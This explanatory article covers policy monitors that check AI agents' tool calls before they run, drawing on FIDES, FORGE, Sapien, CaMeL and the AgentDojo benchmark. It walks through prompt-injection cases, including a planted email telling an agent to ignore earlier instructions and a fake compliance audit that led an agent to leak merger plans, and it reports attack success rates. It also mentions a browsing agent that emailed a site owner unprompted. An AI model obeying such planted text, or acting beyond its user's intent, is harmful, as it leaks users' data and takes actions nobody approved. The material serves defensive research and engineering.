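# Checking an AI agent's actions against explicit policies before they run

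## What is checked, and why the check sits outside the model

An AI agent combines a large language model with tools, which are software functions that read information or take actions, such as opening a mailbox, sending a message or paying a bill. The model cannot run a tool itself. It can only write a request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and supplies its arguments, and an ordinary program then carries out the request or declines to. Researchers at several universities and at companies including Microsoft and Google have built systems that hold back each tool call until it passes a policy, a set of explicit rules that decides whether the call may run. The aim is to keep an agent from doing things its user never wanted, whether somebody has tricked the model or the model has made a mistake.

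### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle on which such agents run. The program that manages the cycle, called the harness, keeps a list of messages, each marked with the role that produced it. A system message holds the developer's standing instructions, and a user message holds the task. The harness sends this list to the model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with either text for the user or a tool call, in a format that lets the harness distinguish the two. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the list as a tool message, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a final answer.

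Before each query, the harness joins all the messages into a single string, so the user's request, the developer's instructions and whatever a tool has just fetched reach the model through the same channel.

Costa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a user who asks an agent to summarise their recent emails on Project X's progress and send the summary to their manager. The first tool call reads the mailbox, and the harness adds the emails to the conversation alongside the user's request. The next call should send the summary to the manager. But suppose one of the emails comes from an outsider and tells its reader to ignore the earlier instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, the next tool call is a well-formed request to send an email, made with the user's own permissions, and only its recipient and contents are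 wrong.

In indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the agent plants instructions in content the agent will read, in order to redirect what it does. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to the way language models work in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, an intruder types a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the field's contents as a command. A language model has no such separation between commands and data, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly, and he recommends planning for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every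 tool the agent has. He therefore thinks designers should put more effort into safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions, and less into keeping malicious text away from it.

Agents also go wrong without an attacker. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "rogue actions" for any tool calls that diverge from the user's intent, whatever the cause. In one of their examples, a browsing agent got a "not found" result, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. A check on the tool call can catch both kinds of failure because it does not depend on knowing why the model proposed the call.

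### A monitor between the request and its execution

Operating systems have long faced a similar problem. A program may contain a bug, or an intruder may take it over, so a separate component, called a reference monitor, checks each sensitive operation against a policy when the program attempts it. In an agent, the reference monitor intercepts each tool call after the model writes it and before the harness runs it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as a black box that may attempt anything and places the whole enforcement layer outside it.

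In the Project X case, the monitor would have the proposed call, addressed to a stranger, and a record that the agent had read an outsider's email before proposing it. A rule against sending messages to outsiders after reading outside mail would block the call, even if nobody had recognised the planted sentence as an attack. A cruder rule against sending anything after reading outside mail would also prevent the theft, but it would keep the summary from reaching the manager. Much of the research on these systems is about blocking attacks without blocking legitimate actions.

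A tool's name is little help in judging whether a call to it is safe. Palumbo and colleagues point out that an email may be harmless when its body depends only on a public document and dangerous when it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. Tiffany and colleagues make the same point about money transfers, which are right when the user has asked for a refund to be paid and theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. A monitor therefore needs information from outside the call, which the designs supply through labels on data, a graph of earlier events or a policy written for the task.

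The monitor can allow the call, block it or ask a person. Rules may conflict, or none may cover the call, so a design has to specify what happens in each case. Palumbo and colleagues let a denial override a permission, and when no rule gives either, they apply a default chosen by whoever deploys the agent. Designs also differ in what happens after a block. The basic loop that Costa and colleagues present aborts, while Palumbo's and Tiffany's groups return the refusal to the agent with an explanation, so that it can correct the call or find another way to meet the user's goal.

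Asking a person has a poor record as a general answer, even though it looks like the safest of the three outcomes. Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many prompts approve them without reading (confirmation fatigue), and that attackers may deceive the person instead of the model. Tiffany and colleagues decline to send blocked calls to the user because they say this shifts enforcement onto the user. They allow for a separate confirmation step before actions such as making a large wire transfer or deleting a code repository, where the user may want a second look even though the action falls within the task.

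### What the designs take on trust

No monitor can check everything, and each design starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls and what the defender assumes is sound. The designs generally assume that the user's request is genuine and the monitor is intact. Content that tools fetch from outside may be hostile, though some sources are more suspect than others. Costa and colleagues contrast a search of a corporate database, which returns confidential but trusted information, with a search of the public web, which returns public and untrusted information. In their threat model, the attacker can tamper with the untrusted data and observe the effects of certain tool calls, but cannot see the exchanges between the harness and the model.

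Costa and colleagues also assume that the tool descriptions are sound, and Tiffany and colleagues assume that tools behave as documented. Neither threat model includes tools with false documentation or calls that take effect without passing through the monitor.

The designs differ in how much they trust the model. In FIDES, a Microsoft system, Costa and colleagues treat the model as part of the trusted configuration. They accept that it may make mistakes or be fooled by what it reads, but they assume that the attacker does not control it. Palumbo and colleagues make no assumption about the model's reasoning in their system, FORGE. Tiffany and colleagues go furthest in Sapien, a Google system. They assume that an attacker may have poisoned the agent's memory or altered the model's weights, and can make the model propose any tool call. They do trust a second model, which writes the policy,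 and they protect it by showing it only the user's request and the tool documentation at the start.

A claim that a policy is secure means little unless the reader knows which attacker its designers had in mind. For example, a model with altered weights could propose a harmful transfer in a conversation that contains no untrusted text. A rule that tests only for the influence of untrusted text would allow the transfer, but a rule that limits payments to recipients the user has named would stop it.

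All three designs also depend on a correct policy. As Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge, the monitor will allow an unsafe action if the rules permit it.

### Instructions, detectors and fixed rules

The simplest alternative to a monitor is a sentence in the system message telling the model never to reveal confidential information. Palumbo and colleagues tested such an instruction on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with access to classified files and an email tool. The agent's task was to summarise an outside document and email the summary, but the document contained instructions disguised as a mandatory compliance audit. In all five trials the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker. With a monitor in place, the attack failed in all five trials under each of three policy configurations. Five trials of one attack on one small model cannot show how often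 such instructions fail in general, but they show that one can fail every time, even when the sender of the document has no access to the system.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better, and anyone arguing for a monitor has to account for that. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He, Zharmagambetov et al., 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a partner in the research, notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that more capable models were not always more robust. Later figures are lower still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from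 Anthropic's own documentation, that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan.

No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but it applies only to those scenarios. Results for one model can vary widely with the setting. According to VentureBeat, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar variation for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat but more often when attacks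 arrived through tools and outside content. Even a low success rate is useful to an attacker who can send a thousand emails for free.

A classifier, which is a model trained to recognise attacks, can screen what the agent reads or what it proposes to do. David C argues that screening for known phrases does little good because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Safeguards around a model can still help a great deal. Anthropic reports that its improved safeguards cut the success rate of an internal attacker against Opus 4.5 in the browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. *StepGuard* (2026) puts a learned guard model just before tool execution, where a reference monitor would also sit. Unlike a monitor that applies written rules, a learned guard can judge situations that no rule covers, but it can also misjudge them. If it reads untrusted text, that text may mislead it too. Tiffany and colleagues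 acknowledge this risk in their own policies, where a model sometimes answers yes-or-no questions.

A deterministic check gives the same verdict whenever the proposed call, the recorded facts and the rules are the same. Rewording the planted sentence doesn't help the attacker unless it changes a fact that the rules test. This guarantee is narrower than a promise that no attack will succeed, but an engineer can examine it before the agent runs by reading the rules to see what they permit.

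### AgentDojo and its two measures

Most of the evidence about these systems comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the chat service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each setting has its own tools and invented data, and some of the data contains slots where the tester can place an attack. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

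AgentDojo pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker goal in that setting, which gives 629 security cases. Later papers report 949. The difference of 320 is the number of cases that eight more attacker goals would add across the 40 workspace tasks. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government extension of the benchmark, did add workspace goals involving mass data theft, and the original project then adopted them.

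Ordinary code checks whether the agent or the attacker succeeded by comparing the simulated mailbox or bank account before and after the run. For user tasks, it also inspects the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

Attack success is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal comes about. Task completion is the share of user tasks that the agent finishes correctly, and papers usually report it both with and without an attack. Neither figure means much alone, because a monitor that blocked every call would bring attack success to zero but also stop the agent from doing the user's work. One of the first defences in the benchmark, a classifier that halted the agent whenever it flagged a tool result, raised so many false alarms that task completion fell significantly.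 Even with no monitor and no attack, the models tested in 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks. The drop in task completion caused by a policy is therefore the difference between the same agent's results with and without the monitor.

The benchmark's own scoring counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the harmful calls, even if a monitor blocks them, so Palumbo and colleagues also report a figure that excludes these blocked attempts. Tiffany and colleagues object that the usual test mixes the strength of the policy with the model's own resistance to injection. They instead assume that the attacker already controls the agent, and ask whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. This test is much harsher, so its percentages are not comparable with those from the usual test.

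Testing with only a fixed set of attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), testers wrote new attacks for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the attack success rate on workspace tasks rose from 11% to 81%. Trying each of five attacks 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is long out of date, but writing new attacks and repeating them still matters for testing any defence whose verdict can vary with the wording of an attack or from one run to the next.

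Most of the tasks take an agent no more than five turns, according to Tiffany and colleagues. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* also uses, has longer workflows and includes outside instructions that the agent should follow. Those instructions pose a problem for any policy that tries to keep third-party text from influencing the agent's decisions.

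## Recording what each value and action depends on

To apply a rule such as "send nothing to outsiders after reading outside mail", a monitor needs a record of what the agent had read before writing each call. Some designs label each piece of data and compute a new label whenever the agent combines data. Others keep a dependency graph, which records the earlier messages and results that may have influenced each event.

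### Labels and the rule for combining them

A label marks how far to trust a piece of data, or who may read it. The simplest scheme for trust has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. The simplest scheme for secrecy also has two, public and secret, and anything derived from both is secret.

Costa and colleagues give each item one label of each kind, which makes four combinations. Trusted public data is the least restricted and untrusted secret data the most. Trusted secret data and untrusted public data can't be ranked against each other because each is more restricted in one respect. This partial ranking is a lattice. It is useful for tracking data because any two labels in it have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The join of "trusted and secret" with "untrusted and public" is "untrusted and secret".

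A single category of secret data is too crude for an office in which different people may see different files. A finer label lists the permitted readers. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cy may read document A, that Ben, Cy and Dee may read document B, and that an agent summarises both. Ana has no right to what came from B, and Dee has no right to what came from A, so only Ben and Cy may read the summary. With ⊔ for the join and ∩ for the people common to both sets, the calculation is:

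{Ana, Ben, Cy} ⊔ {Ben, Cy, Dee} = {Ana, Ben, Cy} ∩ {Ben, Cy, Dee} = {Ben, Cy}

The restriction covers the whole summary, including any sentence that draws on document A alone, unless the system labels sentences separately. If the agent also used a third document that only Dee may read, nobody would be permitted to read the summary, so the agent could not send it to anyone.

Trust labels can also list people, namely everyone who could have written the data. When two sources are combined, the result's label is the union of their lists, since anyone who could edit either source could have influenced the result. If Ana, Ben and Cy could edit one document and Ben, Cy and Dee could edit another, the label on a summary of both lists all four.

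Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the general rule that data z derived from x and y gets the join of their labels, ℓz = ℓx ⊔ ℓy. They call this a conservative over-approximation, because z carries y's restrictions even if nothing in y affected it.

In the design by Costa and colleagues, tools attach the initial labels to their results in a metadata field, using one label for the whole result or separate labels for its parts. The system message and the user's request count as trusted and public by default. When a tool writes to storage, the stored data takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and whatever the tool may have read, so a secret file remains secret when the agent copies it under another name. If the initial labels are wrong, for example because a mail tool marks outsiders' emails as trusted, every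 label computed from them is wrong too.

### Why a model's output depends on everything in view

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one variable to the next. But a language model computes its reply from the whole conversation, and the reply doesn't show which parts influenced it.

Searching a model's reply for copied text isn't enough to find what the reply depends on. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, point out that a model routinely paraphrases, summarises or translates what it has read, so the reply can keep the meaning of a source without any of its wording. Text can also influence a decision without appearing in the result. For example, a web page might lead an agent to choose a different tool.

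Costa and colleagues label each model output with the join of the labels on every message and tool description in the query. In their basic design, this label applies to the choice of tool as well as the arguments. A call that the model proposes after reading an untrusted page counts as untrusted, even if the user supplied every argument word for word.

Joining labels gives the same result regardless of order or repetition, so the harness can keep one running label for the whole conversation. As the agent reads, that label can become more restrictive but never less, which is how label creep begins.

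Costa and colleagues cite a more selective method by Siddiqui and colleagues. It identifies the messages that influenced a response, then has the model answer again from those messages alone. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label because the query that produced it did not include the other messages.

Cai and colleagues' program, NeuroTaint, instead audits the record of a run after it has finished. It compares meanings as well as words. If it finds no trace of a source in a call, it tests whether the agent would still have made the call with that source removed or replaced by neutral text. On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built themselves, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows from untrusted sources to sensitive calls, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. That is useful for an investigation but would be a weak basis for a monitor that has to stop attacks, since 6.5%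 of flows went undetected and an attacker could keep trying until one got through.

Labelling every output with everything in view still doesn't prevent every leak of secrets. Costa and colleagues show that their checks can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers data that passes directly from a secret source to a public destination. It doesn't cover what an onlooker might infer from the agent's choice of tools or the order in which it calls them. To prevent such inferences, a system would in effect have to forbid any tool that may write to a public place once the agent had called one that may read secrets. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive to be practical.

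### FORGE's event graph

A running label is compact, but it doesn't record why a restriction applies, such as which documents made a conversation untrusted and secret. Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE keeps the individual events in a graph. Its nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results, and an edge from one node to another means that the first may have influenced the second.

The idea comes from the study of computer networks. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport (1978) examined what it means for one event to happen before another across many machines. In the version that Palumbo and colleagues use, an agent's earlier events come before its later ones. A message comes before anything that its recipient produces after receiving it. A tool call comes before its result, and the result comes before any event that uses it. If one event precedes a second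 and the second precedes a third, the first also precedes the third.

In the main example, an agent reads a document from an outside vendor, then an internal file, and then tries to send an email. An event in the table counts as influenced by untrusted text if it is untrusted input or depends on an event that already counts. The column for sensitive data works the same way.

| Event | What happens | Influenced by untrusted text | Influenced by sensitive data |
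|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message configures the agent | No | No |
| v1 | The user asks for a summary of the vendor's document | No | No |
| v2 | The agent calls a tool to read that document | No | No |
| v3 | The file system returns the document, which contains a planted instruction | Yes, starts here | No |
| v4 | The agent calls the tool to read a sensitive internal file | Yes | No |
| v5 | The file system returns the file | Yes | Yes, starts here |
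| v6 | The agent proposes an email to an outside recipient | Yes | Yes |

FORGE finds what the email depends on by starting at v6 and following the edges backwards. The file contents at v5 were in the conversation when the model wrote the email call, and they came from the call at v4. The vendor's document, v3, was already in the conversation when the model wrote v4. That document came from the call at v2, which the model wrote after receiving the user's request, v1, and the system message, v0. The backward slice of v6 is the set of all events reached this way, which here includes all six earlier events.

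The slice includes v3, an untrusted input, and v5, a sensitive one. A rule against sending outsiders anything that depends on both untrusted and sensitive data would block the email. If the agent had never opened the internal file, the slice would contain no sensitive data and the rule would allow the email.

The graph also helps anyone investigating the blocked email. The user asked only for a summary of the vendor's document, but the agent then requested an internal file, and the graph records that request as depending on the document. The planted instruction may therefore have prompted the agent both to open the file and to write the email. A running label would have marked the conversation as untrusted and secret but would not have recorded this sequence.

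FORGE collects its edges by wrapping the functions an agent uses to query the model, run tools and exchange messages with other agents. Each time one of these functions produces an event, FORGE records the events that went into it. For a tool result, those are the message that requested the call and any other messages the tool reads. For a model's reply, they are all the messages in the history, because FORGE, like a system of labels, assumes the model may have used any of them and doesn't try to work out which ones it did use.

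*AgentArmor* (2025) describes a different form of record, borrowed from the analysis of ordinary programs. The system uses the trace of a run to build one graph of the order of execution and what controls it, and another of the movement of data, then combines them into a program dependency graph. Because the combined graph keeps the two kinds of link distinct, it can distinguish a document that supplied an email's text from one that led the agent to send an email at all.

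### Extra edges and missing edges

Since an edge means only "may have influenced", many edges will connect unrelated events. Suppose an agent summarises the vendor's document and then, in the same conversation, drafts an email to a customer about a confidential discount the user has approved. The vendor's document may have had no effect on the email, but it was in the history, so the graph connects them. A rule against sending outsiders anything influenced by both untrusted text and sensitive data would block the email needlessly.

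A missing edge can make the monitor allow an action it should block. If FORGE failed to record that the contents of the internal file had reached the model, the slice of v6 would contain untrusted text but no sensitive data, and the monitor would allow the theft even though it applied its rule correctly to the recorded dependencies. Someone usually notices a needless block when an email fails to go out, but a missing edge may leave no sign that anything went wrong. Palumbo and colleagues therefore prefer to record too many edges rather than too few.

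That preference suits rules that block an action if the slice contains something dangerous, but an extra edge becomes the dangerous error when a rule allows an action because of something in the slice. In one deployment, FORGE stops a coding agent from publishing its changes until a security scanner has passed them. A scan covers an edit if the edit lies in the scan's backward slice, so the agent cannot satisfy the rule by running the scanner first and editing afterwards. An extra edge could make FORGE count an edit as scanned when the scanner never examined it. The edge may exist only because the edit was in the model's history when it called the scanner, which doesn't establish that the scanner opened the edited file.

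FORGE also adds some edges by convention. A user's message has no cause inside the system, so FORGE records it as depending on the last message the user could see. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this dependency is not truly causal. The convention keeps a long conversation connected, but it means that a new request can inherit the untrusted influences on the agent's previous reply.

### Information that passes through memory

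Many agents save notes and retrieve them later, which can leave a gap in the record of what a value depends on. In a test case that Cai and colleagues describe, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast in its memory, then retrieves it three days later in a new session and puts it into an operations report. The second session contains only an ordinary look-up and an ordinary report. If the labels were kept only during the first session, nothing connects the report to the confidential document.

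The remedy is to store the labels with the data and restore them when the agent retrieves it. Costa and colleagues' formal model keeps labels on stored data, and FORGE saves its graph to permanent storage with every update. In a real deployment, the memory service must also preserve this information. If it returns plain text with no record of its origin, the monitor must either treat everything in memory as untrusted or risk treating untrusted data as trusted.

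Within a single long run, memory can closely link an action to a much earlier source. A note that an agent writes at step 6 and reads at step 24 is 18 steps away in the log but only one link away in the graph. Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, measured this difference for 454 pairs, each containing a planted text and a later sensitive action. They first counted the steps between the two in the log. Then they added links for notes written and read, identifiers passed from one tool to another, calls the model issued together, and calls and their results. These links shortened the path in 96.9% of the pairs and reduced the median path length from 23 steps to 12.

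The figure is probably higher than in everyday use, because the tasks in these runs were designed to be long and half of the planted attacks relied on saving and retrieving a note. A stricter count, which leaves out the links between calls and results, gave 91.0% for these runs and 33.8% for AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are much shorter and have no such notes.

Hossain and Haldar treat the paths as possible influence and don't claim that the planted text caused the later action. In the runs with two OpenAI models, the size of the difference between the log and the graph did not independently predict whether an attack succeeded. Their results support recording links through memory, but they don't show that a short path is more dangerous than a long one. Path length makes no difference in FORGE, because one path of any length puts a document in the email's slice.

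### Several agents at once

In the trace from v0 to v6, a chronological log would have worked as well as the graph for finding what the email depended on, because one agent did everything in sequence and the email depended on every earlier step. When several agents run at once, the log can also contain earlier steps that the email doesn't depend on.

Suppose one agent reads the vendor's document at 10:01. At 10:02 another agent, working separately, proposes an email containing a confidential offer for a customer. A rule based on the log would block the email because untrusted text appears before it. A rule based on the graph would allow it because no path leads from the vendor's document to the offer. If the second agent had read a message from the first about the document before writing the email, the graph would contain such a path and the rule would block the email.

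More accurate timestamps would not solve this. Rutgers University's *Logical clocks* explains that comparing timestamps in a distributed system cannot establish for certain which of two events came first, and may impose an order on causally unrelated events. The graph leaves such events unordered. Listing the events in any order consistent with the edges turns the graph into a log, but the edges cannot be recovered from the log alone.

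Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a system in which five agents assess whether a class of drugs is linked to a health outcome. An agent needs a supervisor's approval before it queries the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels, and each approval is valid for only one session of that agent. A log may contain approvals from other sessions, so a rule that accepted any earlier approval could allow a query from a session that had none. FORGE instead requires the query to depend on an approval from the same session.

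The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. The monitor blocked 40 attempts, and after each block the agent obtained approval and tried again. The agents reached the correct medical conclusion in all 15 trials both with and without the monitor, but the average run took 67.3 seconds with it and 59.4 without, mainly because of the extra round of approval and retrying. In a separate test with 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor.

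When events arrive from several agents, the monitor must also wait until the record is complete before deciding. FORGE numbers the updates to its graph and delays each check until the policy engine has received everything in the proposed call's backward slice. Palumbo and colleagues identify a case in which this can fail. A function may start several tasks, and those tasks may send messages that FORGE doesn't record individually. If the monitor checks another call while that function is still running, it may use an incomplete graph and miss the event that should have blocked the call.

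## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

An agent's planner chooses the next tool call. In a simple agent, the planner is a language model that receives the whole conversation each time, so one untrusted result taints every later choice. Costa and colleagues measured how much legitimate work is lost when rules refuse calls such as payments once the conversation is untrusted. They added these rules to a basic agent running GPT-4o, along with a label tracking whether the conversation was still trusted. With no attack under way, the agent's task completion on AgentDojo fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack.

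Many of the refused calls had nothing to do with the untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to read three emails and forward them to a colleague, the request already determines which tools to use and who should receive the message. FIDES makes such tasks possible by keeping the emails out of the conversation.

### Variables in FIDES

FIDES adapts the Dual LLM pattern, a design that the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023. It handles the forwarding task in five steps:

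1. The planner, which has received only trusted text, calls the tool that reads the emails.
2. FIDES compares the label on each part of the result with the label on the conversation. If adding a part would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores that part in memory under a new variable name, along with its label.
3. The planner receives the result with variable names in place of the hidden parts. The conversation remains trusted.
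4. The planner writes a call to the messaging tool, with the colleague as the recipient and a variable name as the message.
5. FIDES replaces the name with the stored text and its label, checks the call against the policy, and runs it if the policy allows.

In this call, the choice of tool and the recipient are labeled trusted because the planner wrote them from trusted text alone, while the message is labeled untrusted. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message, which isn't possible with the basic agent's single label.

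FIDES hides only the parts of a tool result that would change the conversation's label, whereas a simpler design would hide every result. The planner can therefore still use trusted fields directly. If the planner needs the contents of a variable, it can call a tool that reveals them. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, and later calls face the same restrictions as in the basic agent.

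### The quarantined model

The planner can forward emails using only variables, but it can't summarise text it hasn't received. To get a summary, it can send the variable and a question to a quarantined model, a language model without tools that reads untrusted text. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, which is untrusted because the emails were, and the planner passes that variable's name to the messaging tool.

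An instruction in one of the emails may still mislead the quarantined model. But that model cannot call tools, and its answer doesn't enter the planner's conversation. The damage is limited to the summary, which an attacker could leave empty, for example.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what the untrusted text contains. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. FIDES lets the planner query the quarantined model for a yes or no on whether there is a request, and then view only that answer.

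The planner specifies a schema for the quarantined model's answer. Constrained decoding enforces the schema by blocking any token that would break it. Limiting the answer to "yes" or "no", for example, prevents it from carrying a new instruction to the planner, as a free-text answer could.

FIDES adds the type of the answer to its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry:

yes-or-no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

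An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for a yes or no and about 1.6 bits for three options. Free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted text. The limit applies to each answer separately, so ten yes-or-no answers can together distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

A schema restricts what an answer can contain, but the answer can still be false. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) apply a similar restriction to an agent's temporary branches, which read untrusted data and return values of a fixed shape. They warn that a hijacked branch can still return a permitted but false value, so whoever deploys the system must decide separately whether to trust that value.

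The calendar example has the same weakness. Once the planner receives confirmation that a request exists, it calls the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants, and passes them to the calendar tool by name. The email's sender chose those details. A policy that also required trusted arguments would prevent this, but it would reject genuine meeting requests from outsiders.

*AgentSys* (2026) extends the restriction to error messages. A short-lived worker converts raw tool output into an object whose fields the main agent declared beforehand. If the conversion fails, the worker returns one of a fixed set of errors, so an attacker can't use an error message to send text to the main agent.

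### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

How much these designs can do depends on whether the data determines the agent's next steps. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data turned out to be. If D is the set of possible starting data and S(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task for data d, the task is data-independent when the sets S(d) have at least one sequence in common:

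⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

Forwarding three emails meets this definition because the planner can pass their contents by name without seeing them. Summarising them also meets it, because a quarantined model can read them instead. The meeting task is data-dependent because the agent should create a calendar event only if the inbox contains a request.

The table shows which designs can complete each kind of task when the planner must base its tool calls on trusted inputs.

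| Task | Basic agent | Variables only | Variables and quarantined model | FIDES, revealing restricted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward three emails to a colleague | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise them and send the summary | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Create an event if one asks for a meeting | No | No | No | Yes, if the policy accepts an untrusted yes or no |
| Do whatever the emails ask | No | No | No | No |

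FIDES can partly handle the last task if the planner supplies a list of possible actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email, and the quarantined model picks one. FIDES can't carry out an arbitrary request from an email without revealing the text and tainting the conversation.

Costa and colleagues classify 95% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 90% of its travel tasks as data-independent, but only about 56% of its banking tasks and 57% of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants the agent to do.

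### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

The security test used GPT-4o and an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. With policy checks off, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the basic agent and 21 on FIDES. Some attacks on FIDES succeeded because nothing stopped its planner from revealing an untrusted variable and acting on it. With checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The policies were enough to stop the attacks, and the variables let the agent complete more work under those policies.

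The figure of zero successful attacks depends on what counts as a success. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three against FIDES with checks on, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection. Across all the designs, they excluded calls the monitor had blocked, actions the policies allowed, and injections that only changed the agent's text, such as one that made it recommend a particular place to visit.

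Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, but a real deployment wouldn't know in advance where attacks could appear. Their rule for payments checked whether the decision to pay was trusted but ignored the labels on the arguments, so it would accept an account number taken from an untrusted bill. They left constrained decoding out of these tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the results are little evidence of how well restricted answers work.

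The next table gives task completion without an attack, as the simple average of the four AgentDojo settings.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic, checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Costa and colleagues calculated that, with checks off, handling variables lowered FIDES's completion rate by 6.3 points with o1 and by 23.7 points with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model.

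On these averages, FIDES with checks on completed about 23 points fewer tasks than the unprotected basic agent with o1 and 34 points fewer with GPT-4o. Some of that loss is deliberate, as in the banking tasks that require following instructions from a file. Travel was the only setting where FIDES did worse than the basic agent even when both had checks on. The policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted conversation, so variables helped little.

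Another part of the loss came from poor choices by the planner. In one Slack task, it requested a list of channels although the user had already named the channel, and the list made the conversation untrusted. FIDES doesn't give the planner the policies. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, does, and it also requires the planner to justify revealing a variable before revealing it. On data-independent tasks, these changes raised completion without human help by up to 25% over FIDES.

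Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. By default, FIDES hides untrusted results behind variables and sends questions about them to a quarantined model. This requires running a second model and leaves the main model with summaries instead of the original text. The default also depends on developers labelling their data sources, because the framework treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* still lists constrained decoding as a next step.

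### Plans fixed before the agent reads anything

The FIDES planner still chooses one call at a time. A stricter approach is to have the planner write the whole plan before any tool runs, as CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes CaMeL as using one model to turn the user's request into a program and a quarantined model to interpret untrusted results while the program runs. The first model never receives those results, so they can't lead it to rewrite the program.

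Kolluri and colleagues explain most clearly how CaMeL differs from FIDES. CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what tools return, so it rules out some data-dependent work from the start. A FIDES agent can attempt that work by revealing a variable and changing course, but this taints the conversation, and the policy may block the action at the end.

The two systems also record different information about data. Girrens and Wang explain that CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, then checks that record against a policy written for each tool. These policies can express conditions that comparing labels cannot, but the protection then depends on every tool's policy being complete and correct.

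*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) groups FIDES with CaMeL as a system that fixes its plan before running any tools. Girrens and Wang instead class FIDES as interleaved, meaning it alternates between planning and running tools. Their description fits the algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, in which FIDES queries the planner again after each tool result.

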